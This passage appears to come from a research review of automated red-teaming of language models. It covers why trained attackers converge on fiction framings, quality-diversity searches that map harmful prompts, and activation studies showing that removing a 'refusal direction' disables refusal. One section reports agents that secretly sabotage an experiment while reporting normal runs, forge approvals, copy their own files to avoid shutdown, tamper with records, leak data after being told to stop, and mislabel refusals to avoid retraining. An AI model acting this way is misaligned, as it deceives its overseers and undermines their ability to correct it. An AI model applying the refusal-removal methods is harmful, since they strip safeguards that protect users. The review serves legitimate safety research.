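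Part of the fall comes from longer prompts, which tend to have more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, ADR was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The stated uncertainty is also too small, because Tava decided when to stop partly based on interim results.

ADR measures how varied the attacker's prompts are within a fixed request. It does not measure whether the target keeps producing the same harm. Requests for a phishing email and a fake news article lead to different harms, but ADR would fall if the attacker wrapped each of them in the same few stories. ADR also provides no information about the target's internal state or persona.

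### Six possible causes

A second paper, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looked for where in the training loop the narrowing begins. It compared three versions of the experiment. In the co-trained version, attacker and target both learned, as before. In the frozen version, only the attacker learned. The half-step version also trained both but halved the attacker's learning rate, so each update changed the attacker less. Tava also re-examined the records of the three earlier runs.

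| Possible cause | What Tava found | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse most attacks, so few still work | ADR fell sooner when the target was frozen | Not needed for narrowing |
| Some prompts succeed more often for reasons unrelated to training | Prompts resembling earlier successes did better in all three versions | Present, source unknown |
| The reward makes successful prompts more common, which leads to more of the same | Successful prompts were less varied than the full set in all 72 updates of the earlier runs | Fits the data, but not tested directly |
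| Each update uses at most 512 prompts, which may be unrepresentative | The selected prompts were about as varied as the rest | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow region | ADR still fell to 0.705 in the half-step version | Ruled out as the main cause |
| ADR falls because prompts become longer | Adjusting for length raised the final ADR by 0.05 to 0.14 | Explains part of the fall |

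The most surprising result is that the attacker narrowed sooner against a frozen target than against one trained alongside it, even though a target that keeps blocking attacks might be expected to leave fewer options. After 12 iterations, ADR was 0.496 with the frozen target and 0.891 with co-training. After 24, the two were almost level, at 0.519 and 0.552, so co-training delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

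Active Attacks also retrained its target, and in that study the retraining kept the attacker's prompts varied. The results may differ because Active Attacks retrained the target more thoroughly. Tava's updates used at most 96 examples and took about 12 optimization steps, and in the last few iterations 57% to 65% of the attacker's training prompts still succeeded against the updated target. When most prompts still succeed, training puts little pressure on the attacker to change them. Active Attacks used 200 steps and all the successful prompts collected so far. It also reset the attacker, which Tava did not.

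That leaves the second and third causes in the table, which work together. Tava matched each new prompt to the most similar one the attacker had written for the same request one iteration earlier. If that earlier prompt had succeeded, the new one was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed. This advantage was about the same whether the target was frozen or adapting. It steers training toward prompts similar to earlier successes, and the reward then makes those prompts more common.

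Tava set β at 0.005. By the formula, a five-percentage-point advantage in success rate would then multiply the odds of the more successful family over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This figure is only a rough guide, since GRPO rescales the rewards and 24 updates may not bring the attacker close to the optimum. But it suggests that the penalty was far too weak to preserve variety.

The attacker came to favor one opening even though prompts with other openings still succeeded about half the time. In the last four iterations of the co-trained version, between 83% and 88% of the attacker's training prompts began with the same four words. Over the last six, prompts with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and all the others 52%. With the frozen target, the figures were 60% and 47%. Someone who saw only the attacker's output might wrongly conclude that the target had one weakness.

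It is not clear why some prompts start with an advantage. Successful prompts were already less varied than the full set at the first update, before reinforcement could have had much effect, so training alone doesn't explain the advantage. It could reflect a real weakness in the target or a bias in the judge. Tava used one automated judge and had no people check its decisions. Scoring the same prompts with a second judge, or sending them to a different target, would help separate these explanations. Testing whether the reward amplifies the advantage would require changing the reward.

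Each version of the experiment also ran only once, from a single random seed, which matters most for the comparison at iteration 12. The co-trained and frozen versions had identical settings for their first two iterations, but their ADR differed by 0.16 by the second. The co-trained run also kept unusually varied prompts. Three earlier runs with an adapting target had ADRs of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12. The frozen run's 0.496 is still low compared with the average of all four adapting-target runs, 0.763, but that gap is 0.27, whereas the gap with the co-trained run alone is about 0.40. The finding that prompts narrow without an adapting target is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much sooner they do.

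### Why fiction keeps coming up

Tava's attackers often ended up using the same kind of trick as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers. An automated labeller sorted the successful prompts from the first study into seven strategies. At the start of training, most successful prompts asked for the content in another format, such as a translation, a list or code. Prompts framed as fiction or as a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three.

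GPT-4.1 and Phi-4-mini are different models, so this could be a weakness that they share. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker on scores from GPT-4.1, while Tava used a classifier built for a safety benchmark, so a quirk of one judge can't account for both results. The instructions for Tava's attacker contained no descriptions or examples of strategies, so they didn't suggest this one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their attacker a strategy to follow and rewarded it for complying, which could have influenced the outcome.

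But both studies took their requests from AdvBench and used the same attacker model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. By the formula, an attack's final share depends on how often the starting model writes it as well as how often it succeeds. If this Qwen model already writes stories often before training, it could settle on fiction against many targets, including some that are more vulnerable to another kind of attack. Training other attacker models against the same two targets would show how much of the pattern is due to Qwen.

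The pattern varied even with the same attacker. In Tava's first study, fiction and hypotheticals accounted for 79%, 63% and 32% of successes at the last update of the three runs. In the second, the attacker facing the frozen target went back and forth between hypotheticals and format changes.

The attackers in *Active Attacks* did not use fiction in the published examples. Their prompts were limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a story. They also had no difficult request to disguise, since they could earn the reward by finding a plain question that the target was already willing to answer.

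## What searches rewarded for variety find

A trained attacker settles on a few attacks because repeating an old success earns as much reward as finding a new one. Other searches remove that incentive by rewarding attacks that differ from earlier ones, or by keeping a separate record for each kind of prompt so that one successful kind can't displace the rest. If such a search still finds only a few attacks, that would be better evidence that the target has few weaknesses. If it finds many, the trained attacker's narrow range probably came from its training method.

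These searches vary only the attack text, so even a very varied set of attacks could all put the model in the same internal failure state.

### How MAP-Elites works

MAP-Elites is an algorithm from evolutionary computing that keeps the best solution of each type instead of the best overall. Munshi and colleagues used it to map where language models fail. With their settings, it works like this:

1. The researchers choose features of a prompt and divide them into cells. Here the features were indirectness, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical, and claimed authority, from none to that of an expert or administrator. Each runs from 0 to 1 in 25 steps, which gives 625 cells.
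2. The program starts with 100 seed prompts. A language model scores each one on the two features, which determines its cell, and two judges score the target's response for harm.
3. The program picks a filled cell at random and alters its prompt. Half of the alterations shift the prompt along one of the two features. The others paraphrase it, swap nouns, add a short suffix or blend it with another prompt.
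4. The program tests the altered prompt on the target. If its cell is empty, or if it scores higher than the prompt already there, it takes the cell.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 15,000 times.

A prompt with a harm score of 0.6 would not replace one that scores 0.9 in the same cell, but the search would keep it if the cell were empty. The search can therefore use weak prompts from previously empty cells as parents, even when other cells hold stronger ones.

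The judges score each response from 0 to 1 in ten harm categories, including violence, fraud and malware, and the highest of the ten scores is the harm score. Munshi and colleagues count a cell as harmful if its best prompt scores above 0.5, and they define a basin as a connected region of harmful cells. They mapped Meta's Llama-3-8B and two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5-Mini.

| Target model | Filled cells | Harmful cells | Harmful share of filled cells | Mean score | Peak score |
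|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Munshi and colleagues' central claim is that diverse prompts within a basin tend towards similar failures. They describe Llama-3-8B's map as one massive basin, GPT-OSS-20B's as a mosaic of harmful and safe cells, and GPT-5-Mini's as uniformly safe. They also argue that a broad class of input defences can't remove such basins.

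### Do the maps show basins?

The maps don't measure whether the failures are similar. A cell counts as harmful if any response in it scored above 0.5 in any category, and taking the maximum hides which category that was. One cell could hold a request for malware and the next hate speech, and both would look the same on the map. Publishing the highest-scoring category for each cell would allow a simple first check.

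Even if neighbouring cells did produce the same harm, this could be because their prompts were derived from one another. The program fills new cells mostly by altering prompts from cells it has already filled, and half of the alterations change only the framing. Many neighbouring cells therefore probably contain rewordings of the same request. Restarting the search from unrelated seed prompts would show whether the same harm still appears in the same place.

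Connectedness is also weak evidence when almost everything is harmful. Shuffling Llama-3-8B's scores among its 394 filled cells would still leave a harmful cell's filled neighbours harmful about 94% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B is a better test because a third of its filled cells are safe. For that model, Munshi and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can flip the result, which would be unexpected inside a wide basin.

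Each cell also shows the best of many attempts. On Llama-3-8B, the search tested about 38 prompts for every cell it filled. If the search had spread its prompts evenly across those cells and each had an independent 7% chance of succeeding, about 94% of the cells would have ended up harmful. Random prompts with the same budget filled only 33 cells, but 30 of those were harmful too. The high share of harmful cells reflects how easily Llama-3-8B fails and how many prompts the search tried, and it would be about the same whether or not the failures formed a region.

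The harmful share also depends heavily on the search method. On GPT-OSS-20B, MAP-Elites, which rewards variety, filled 227 cells, of which 146 (64.3%) were harmful. A method that searches a branching tree of prompts filled 160, of which 68 (42.5%) were harmful, and the attacker-model method of Chao and colleagues filled 395, of which 73 (18.5%) were harmful. Rewarding variety thus produced about twice as many harmful cells as either of the other methods. But all three methods searched the same model, so each map must partly reflect where its search looked.

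Chao and colleagues' method does not reward variety, yet it filled nearly as much of the grid on Llama-3-8B as MAP-Elites did (61% against 63%) and far more of it on GPT-OSS-20B. Results can also vary between repeated runs. With a smaller budget of 3,000 queries, three runs on Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 harmful cells with a standard deviation of 84. Three runs on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85, with a standard deviation of about 1.

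The choice of axes also affects the wording of successful prompts. Their most common words included "story", "character", "professor" and "research". Trained attackers settled on similar fiction, but here the grid required it. The program has to write hypotheticals and metaphors to fill the cells for indirect requests, and invent experts to fill the cells for high authority. Different axes, such as the prompt's language or length, would have produced a different vocabulary.

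The maps have horizontal bands where the harm score changes abruptly at certain levels of claimed authority. Munshi and colleagues suggest that models recognize authority in discrete steps. Alternatively, the language model that scores the prompts may tend to give round scores, which would leave some rows with few attempts. The paper lists twelve cells where five further models all failed, and every coordinate of those cells is 8, 10, 13, 15, 18, 20 or 21. All but 21 match scores from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, rounded to the nearest cell.

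### A ceiling at exactly one half

GPT-5-Mini's peak score was 0.50 under every method tested, including random prompts. Munshi and colleagues call this a hard ceiling and attribute it to strong alignment. It is more likely to come from the scoring. Their configuration gives equal weight to the judges' votes and to the average of their probabilities, which suggests

score = 0.5 × (share of judges who vote "unsafe") + 0.5 × (average probability).

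If both judges vote "safe", the first term is zero and the score can't exceed 0.50. The suffix attack on GPT-OSS-20B also peaked at exactly 0.50, which fits this explanation.

The average of 0.47 is odd, however. With no unsafe votes, it would require an average probability of harm of 0.94, and a judge that thought a response was 94% likely to be harmful would hardly vote "safe". The numbers make more sense if the judges were reporting confidence in their own verdicts. A score of 0.47 would then mean they were almost certain the response was harmless.

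GPT-5-Mini may well be as robust as the paper concludes, since a response that both judges called unsafe in the same category would have scored above 0.50. But the plateau at 0.47 is probably not a feature of the model. The threshold also sits exactly at the ceiling, and lowering it to 0.40 would have counted at least 70% of GPT-5-Mini's filled cells as harmful.

The results row for the suffix attack on Llama-3-8B can't be right as printed. It reports 173 harmful cells and 7.2% coverage, but 7.2% of 625 cells is 45. This row shouldn't be used to compare MAP-Elites with suffix attacks on that model.

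Cells that appear safe may still contain stronger attacks that the search missed. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to attack models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions. They note that the best attack found in a cell is only a lower bound on how bad that cell can be. Prompts within one cell can also differ greatly in meaning, and the grid may not cover some kinds of attack.

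A search can cover nearly all of a map and still miss a severe failure. To show this, researchers built an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity, and "repaired" every cell the search reached. The worst remaining cell did not change between 55% and 82% coverage. At 96% coverage, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

### How many kinds of attack there are depends on the measure

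In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) reward variety without a fixed grid by letting the categories form during the search. Their program groups similar prompts into species. They compared two ways to measure similarity, embedding distance and a language model's estimate of whether each prompt logically implies the other. By default, the program picks one species at random and takes both parents from it, so that a single successful lineage is less likely to take over. If the search stalls, it draws parents from several species.

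They first grouped the same 3,139 prompts by embedding distance and by logical implication, in both cases linking any prompts that were close enough. Embedding distance produced 167 species, and only 1.7% of the grouped prompts were off-topic for their species. Logical implication produced 10 species, one of which contained 96% of the grouped prompts, and about 81% of the grouped prompts were off-topic. The number of kinds of attack in the collection therefore depended on which measure they used.

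The giant species formed through chains of similar prompts. If prompt A is close to B and B is close to C, the rule groups all three, even if A and C have nothing in common. The same problem affects basins, which Munshi and colleagues also define by connection. Two prompts at opposite ends of a basin may be linked by the cells between them but otherwise have little in common.

Shelar and Desell then ran live searches against Llama 3.1 8B, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts for each version. All versions started from the same 50 prompts and used the same judge, which scored responses for illicit content. With the linking rule, the 50 best prompts had a median score of 0.80 whichever measure the search used.

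The two versions of the search found very different attacks. In the highest score band, the embedding version had 21 species covering 20 topics. The implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts covering only seven topics, and 34 of them descended from a single seed prompt about attacking databases. Both versions had the same target, so the concentration on one topic came from the search.

Diversity among the 50 best prompts fell over time in every version, including those designed to protect it. Part of this decline is probably unavoidable, since the researchers selected these prompts only for their harm scores. The decline also means a search can preserve many species while its most successful attacks become more alike.

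### Attackers rewarded for novelty

In 2024, Beutel and colleagues applied similar ideas to trained attackers. They gave each attacker a goal that a language model had generated from a large set of earlier harmful requests. The attacker received less reward if its prompt strayed far from an example for that goal. In some versions it then made several attempts in a row, and each new attempt received more reward the less it resembled the most similar earlier one. A further refinement removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal, so the attacker had to vary its style rather than its subject to earn the reward.

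The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo. Diversity is based on the distance between prompt embeddings, and success means that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response.

| Attacker | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.24 | 1% |
| Rewarded only for harm | 0.02 | 96% |
| Bonus for differing from recent batches | 0.08 | 69% |
| Generated goals and examples | 0.11 | 89% |
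| Also rewarded for differing from its own earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% |
| Same, but comparing style only | 0.14 | 79% |

Rewarding variety made the prompts several times more diverse but modestly less successful. The attacker rewarded only for harm had collapsed to a narrow range of prompts, even though GPT-4 Turbo had many other weaknesses. Active Attacks later found a similar pattern on smaller models.

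However, the attackers mostly pursued the moderation score and largely ignored their assigned goals, though each determined half of their reward for success. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether responses fulfilled the assigned goal, success fell to 15% for the attacker with goals and examples and 3% for those that made several attempts. The search was therefore less directed than intended. Their diversity measures compare prompts and not responses, so they can't show whether the attackers drifted towards the same harm.

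Diversity measures can also overstate variety. The attacker given a bonus for differing from recent batches scored four times higher on diversity than the one rewarded only for harm, but when Beutel and colleagues read its prompts, they found them fairly uniform.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, penalized whole strategies instead of single prompts. Their attacker models, which they call investigators, learn to write a prompt x that makes the target produce a chosen text y. After each round of training, the researchers train a new investigator with the reward

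log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y).

Here p is the target's probability of producing y, and q is the average probability that the earlier investigators would write x. The reward falls as q rises. With λ = 2, the value used for harmful requests, a prompt that the earlier investigators were 100 times more likely to write than another must make y 10,000 times more probable to get the same reward.

Four investigators, one per round, attacked Llama 3.1 8B on 50 AdvBench requests, with 25 attempts per request. The first succeeded on 98% of the requests. The next three, each penalized for resembling its predecessors, succeeded on 88%, 80% and 86%. So the target was also vulnerable to strategies other than the one the first investigator almost always used.

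The penalty applies to wording, though, so prompts can use new words for the same strategy. The published examples from the first two rounds both ask the target to play a villain. The pattern is clearer in another test, where the target had to produce an exact harmful sentence. The success rate stayed above 95% in every round, and a measure of the prompts' unpredictability rose from 0.107 to 1.697. Yet the published example from each round includes the sentence and tells the target to repeat it. The objective could explain the recurrence here, because copying is the easiest way to get an exact sentence.

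Li and colleagues also report eliciting "aberrant behaviors", such as compulsive rituals and intrusive thoughts. The researchers chose these behaviours in advance, so eliciting them does not by itself suggest a hidden personality. They used GPT-4o to extract descriptions from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and trained investigators to produce responses that matched them. The investigators succeeded on about 81% of 3,804 descriptions, and penalizing earlier strategies made almost no difference.

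The published prompts also specify the character that the target adopts. They tell it to rewrite a passage in the voice of someone who struggles to throw things away. The behaviour listed for that example is skin picking, but the prompts from all four stages of training are about clutter. Either the paper mislabels the example or the investigators kept returning to one theme. In either case, the experiment doesn't show what Llama would do if no one specified a disorder.

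### Exploring simulated deployments

People can also search for variety themselves by inventing many different situations. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report published by Anthropic on failures in models from six developers working as agents with access to files, code and messages. The researchers imagined ways an agent might fail, wrote each one up as a simulated deployment, and used an auditor model to play the other characters. They read the transcripts, kept revising the promising scenarios, and then ran the finished ones on many models, usually 20 times per model.

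| Failure | How often it occurred | What guided the search |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaging an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20; Kimi K2.6 1 of 20; ten other models never | Revised mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Interfering with the experiment openly but without permission | All twelve models, in 2 to 13 of 20 runs | Same scenario |
| Altering company records to hide possible fraud | 11 of 13 models, in up to 20 of 20 runs | Revised largely against Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
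| Mislabelling another model's refusal to protect it from retraining | Five Claude models 62% to 86%; four models from other developers 1% to 14% | Transcripts chosen for values that Claude models often defend |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 7 of 13 models, in at most 3 of 20 runs | Later revised mainly against Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Record tampering is the best evidence that a failure recurs across models. In the scenario that tests for it, a founder who is closing a company asks an agent on his laptop to clean up a file that lists a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the records in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19. The researchers had developed the scenario largely against other models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which altered the records in only 2 runs. Tuning the scenario to a particular model therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek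 V4 and Grok 4.3 failed.

But the same scenario produced opposite failures. GPT-5.5 altered records in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs it refused to help, and in at least one it sent information from the founder's laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors, after the founder told it to stop. If the scenario pushed the model towards a single failure state, these outcomes should have been more alike.

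Almost all the secret sabotage came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did it in different settings. In the main scenario, Gemini worked for an AI lab and objected to an experiment on another model. It quietly disabled the experiment and reported a normal run. As a security agent, it made unauthorized changes and forged an approval. As an agent facing shutdown, it made a secret copy of its own files. Its technical methods differed, but it hid its actions in all three cases.

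This is closer to a recurring failure than anything on the basin maps, because the researchers compared what the model did and not just a harm score. Their hypotheses still guided the search, since they wrote scenarios in which an agent had a reason to resist its operators and selected the transcripts that showed the clearest failures. In 12 of the 20 lab runs, Gemini also mentioned that it might be in a test. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so suspicion doesn't obviously account for the sabotage, but there are too few runs to rule that out.

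Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, since a low rate may only mean that they didn't find the right version of a scenario for that model. The mislabelling result is especially hard to compare across developers. In all of the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to take part in surveillance or in experiments meant to distress AI systems, and the researchers did not search as hard for causes that other developers' models might defend.

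Some of these failures also differ in kind from a jailbreak, in which a model stops acting on its safety training. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4.8 that labelling a refusal accurately would train future models not to refuse, it gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When they told it instead that the accurate label would protect the refusal, the figure fell to 3%. Opus 4.8 seems to have been defending behaviour it treated as right, so the values instilled by its safety training may have caused the failure.

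## Whether successful attacks share an internal state

Attacks with very different texts may have the same effect inside the target model. Researchers test this by recording the model's activations while it processes different attacks. On average, different kinds of attack shift the activations in fairly similar ways. Researchers find less similarity when they try to predict which attempts will succeed or trace an attack through the model's individual components.

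### The refusal direction

Most of these studies start from the refusal direction, which has the formula

r = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} a(x) − (1/|S|) Σ_{x∈S} a(x).

H is a set of harmful requests, S is a set of harmless ones, |H| and |S| are their sizes, and a(x) is the activation for request x at a chosen layer and token. Researchers usually choose a token near the end of the prompt because by then the model has processed the whole request.

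In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues tested whether this direction controls refusal. They removed it from the model's activations using

a′ = a − (a · r̂) r̂,

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. In the three-number toy model, this turns (4, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2). With the direction gone, models answered harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Removing it had little effect on other abilities, except that scores fell on a test of truthfulness.

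Removing one direction was enough to stop the tested models from refusing. Some jailbreaks may not remove that direction, and those that do may still leave the model in different states.

### Departure and destination

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, with refusal along the first, and a harmful request starts at (4, 0). One successful attack shifts the activation by (−3, 2) and another by (−3, −2).

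Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Each shift has a cosine of 3/√13 ≈ 0.83 with (−1, 0), the direction that points directly away from refusal, but the cosine between the two shifts is only (9 − 4)/13 ≈ 0.38. Both attacks move away from refusal, but they end four units apart, at (1, 2) and (1, −2).

Removing the refusal part of each shift leaves (0, 2) and (0, −2), which point in opposite directions. One way to test whether real attacks share more than a move away from refusal is therefore to remove the refusal part of their shifts and measure how much similarity remains.

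### Attack types shift activations in similar ways

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, came close to running this test. They applied 26 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. The types included role-play, restrictions on style, requests split into parts, and gradient-optimized suffixes. Their main analysis covered four models that are easy to attack and used the 12 to 14 types that worked on each.

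For each type of attack, they computed a jailbreak vector. They took the activation for a request with the attack, subtracted the activation for the same request without it, and averaged the differences over 282 requests. They measured activations at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer.

All the vectors for a given model pointed in broadly similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.66 depending on the model. To interpret this roughly, suppose each vector is the sum of a part shared by all attacks and a part specific to one attack, and the specific parts are unrelated. The cosine similarity is then the fraction of each vector's squared length that comes from the shared part, which would be about half to two thirds.

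Activations in language models tend to lie in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look similar. Ball and colleagues checked for this with two control vectors, one from unsuccessful translations into Italian and one representing happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than the jailbreak vectors were to each other.

The researchers also computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the words. This direction is closely related to the refusal direction, and adding it made models refuse harmless questions. On three of the four models, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from it. But removing it from the jailbreak vectors made them only slightly less similar to each other, whereas in the two-number example the similarity would have dropped from 0.38 to −1. Real attack types therefore share something besides a loss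 of perceived harmfulness.

The extra similarity could come from the form of the prompts. Most jailbreaks wrap the request in additional instructions, and a translation into Italian doesn't, so the Italian control can't rule this out. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a detector trained on plain harmful requests also fired on 78% of harmless prompts in a jailbreak template, so wrappers can affect what researchers read from activations. A better control for the jailbreak vectors would put harmless questions in the same wrappers, or use wrappers that fail to jailbreak the model.

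The vectors aren't specific to successful attacks either. On Vicuna 13B, an attack type based on poems worked on about 115 of the 352 requests (33%), so at least 167 of the 282 pairs used to compute its vector must have been failures. The vector describes the average effect of that kind of prompt, whether or not the model complies.

### Reversing one attack with another's vector

Ball and colleagues tested whether the similarity affects behaviour by subtracting jailbreak vectors from the model's activations while it processed attacks that had succeeded before. They used 20 examples of each attack type and scaled all the vectors to the same length. The table shows the percentage of attacks that still succeeded, averaged over all the vectors.

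| Target model | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness direction | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

A vector from one type of attack stopped nearly all attacks of every type. The vector from gibberish suffixes also stopped every readable jailbreak on the three models where the researchers could build it. A random vector stopped a fair number of attacks too, but often by adding noise, and sometimes the answer no longer addressed the question. With most jailbreak vectors, the model refused directly.

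Removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors reduced their advantage over a random vector by about 70% on the two Vicuna models and by about half on Qwen. On these three models, the harmfulness direction therefore accounts for much of the vectors' ability to stop other attacks, even though it accounts for little of their geometric similarity. Removing it made almost no difference on MPT, so whatever MPT's attacks have in common must be something else.

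Ball and colleagues also found that adding jailbreak vectors made models comply with harmful requests, and that adding a random vector was much less effective. The jailbreak vectors therefore contain at least part of what makes the attacks work.

Still, a larger drop in perceived harmfulness did not mean a more successful attack. On Qwen, a role-play attack with a villainous confidant succeeded on 96% of requests but reduced perceived harmfulness less than many other attacks did. The attacks that reduced it most, which used distracting tasks and poems, did not have the highest success rates. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing perceived harmfulness is a central shared mechanism but not the only one.

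### Predicting which attempts succeed

If successful attacks share an internal signature, a probe that has learned the signature from some attacks should recognize it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on a dataset they describe as 10,800 attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. (That would give 10,500, so one of the figures is slightly off.)

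They trained probes to predict whether the model would comply, using its activation at the last token of the prompt. Some probes were linear, which means they took a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. Others were small neural networks, which can also detect combinations of numbers. On attack methods that had appeared in the probes' training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of the five models and at least 70% on the other two.

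The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the probes' training data in turn. On attempts from the missing method, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 64% on four models, depending on the model and the kind of probe. It was higher, at 74% to 79%, on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no explicit safety fine-tuning. They concluded that different methods exploit distinct features of the prompt and share no universal signature.

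This can be true even though jailbreak vectors are similar, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compared the average effects of different attack types, and those averages mix successful and failed attempts. Kirch and colleagues tried to separate the successes from the failures. Ten methods could all push activations away from refusal while some other property determines which attempts succeed.

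The probes could also have failed even if the same property determined success for every method. A probe learns a direction and a cutoff along it. Suppose that attack A leaves the refusal component at 1 when it succeeds and 2 when it fails, while attack B leaves it at 2.5 and 3.5. Lower values mean success for both attacks, but a probe trained on A with its cutoff at 1.5 would label every attempt by B a failure. If B succeeds 60% of the time, the probe's accuracy on B is 40%, even though it learned the right direction.

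Something like this probably happened on Llama 3.2 3B. The strongest attack on that model succeeded only 14% of the time, so predicting failure every time would have been right for at least 86% of any method's attempts. The probes' accuracy averaged 55% to 64%, so they predicted success far too often. A better test would check whether the probe ranks successful attempts above failed ones within each missing method, because the ranking doesn't depend on the cutoff.

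Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to steer models on 100 harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. With the best neural-network probes, pushing activations towards predicted success raised average compliance from 21.0% to 41.0%, and pushing the other way cut it to 4.8%. Linear probes moved it only to 27.8% and 15.2%. The probes were trained on jailbreak prompts but changed behaviour on requests without one, so at least some of what they learned wasn't tied to the wording of particular attacks. The researchers say universal features may exist in a form their probes can't capture.

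The evidence from suffix attacks fits this reading. How far a suffix pushed the model away from refusal predicted its success well on three of four models. A common direction can therefore help predict success within one method even when no single cutoff works for every method.

### Refusal has more than one dimension

The refusal direction is an average, and it may not be the only direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for others. Adding more of such a direction had to make refusal more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

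They found entire cones of such directions. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to one another. In two dimensions, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither number is negative. Removing (1, 0), (0, 1) or a mixture such as (3, 1) would each stop refusal. Two attacks could then disable refusal through shifts with a cosine of zero.

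Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The directions in these cones became less reliable as the cones gained dimensions, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, since later layers mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. The researchers therefore applied a stricter test, looking for directions where removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They found several, though each additional one had less effect on refusal. Removing several at once suppressed refusal more than removing one, and removing four or more suppressed it more than removing the standard refusal direction.

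Prompts can affect at least one of these extra directions. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized suffixes to suppress it as well as to produce an agreeable opening, and the suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction by hand. But the researchers had to add this aim to the search, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary attacks use the extra directions, or whether they mostly use the standard one.

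The extra directions may also be less distinct than they appear, because the researchers optimized all of them towards the same target answers, which they had produced by manipulating the standard refusal direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, steering along components away from the standard direction did not control refusal, and at the strengths needed for a defence it ruined the text. But removing the standard direction raised the success rate of plain harmful requests only from 10.5% to 41.5%, so refusal there didn't depend entirely on that direction either.

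A model can also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some kinds involved crime or hate speech. Others involved incomplete questions, tasks the model can't perform, or harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. The cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

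Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often a model refused. On Gemma 2 9B, each raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful requests and 93% on harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a statement that the model has no body.

Removing the directions gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues removed either a direction computed from one kind of refusal or a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds, and compared how many of the model's refusals of harmful requests disappeared.

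| Target model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all eleven kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |

The mixture's success suggests that the kinds of refusal have a common core. The researchers found the same pattern when they broke the activations into smaller features. Some features were active in all eleven kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to one or a few.

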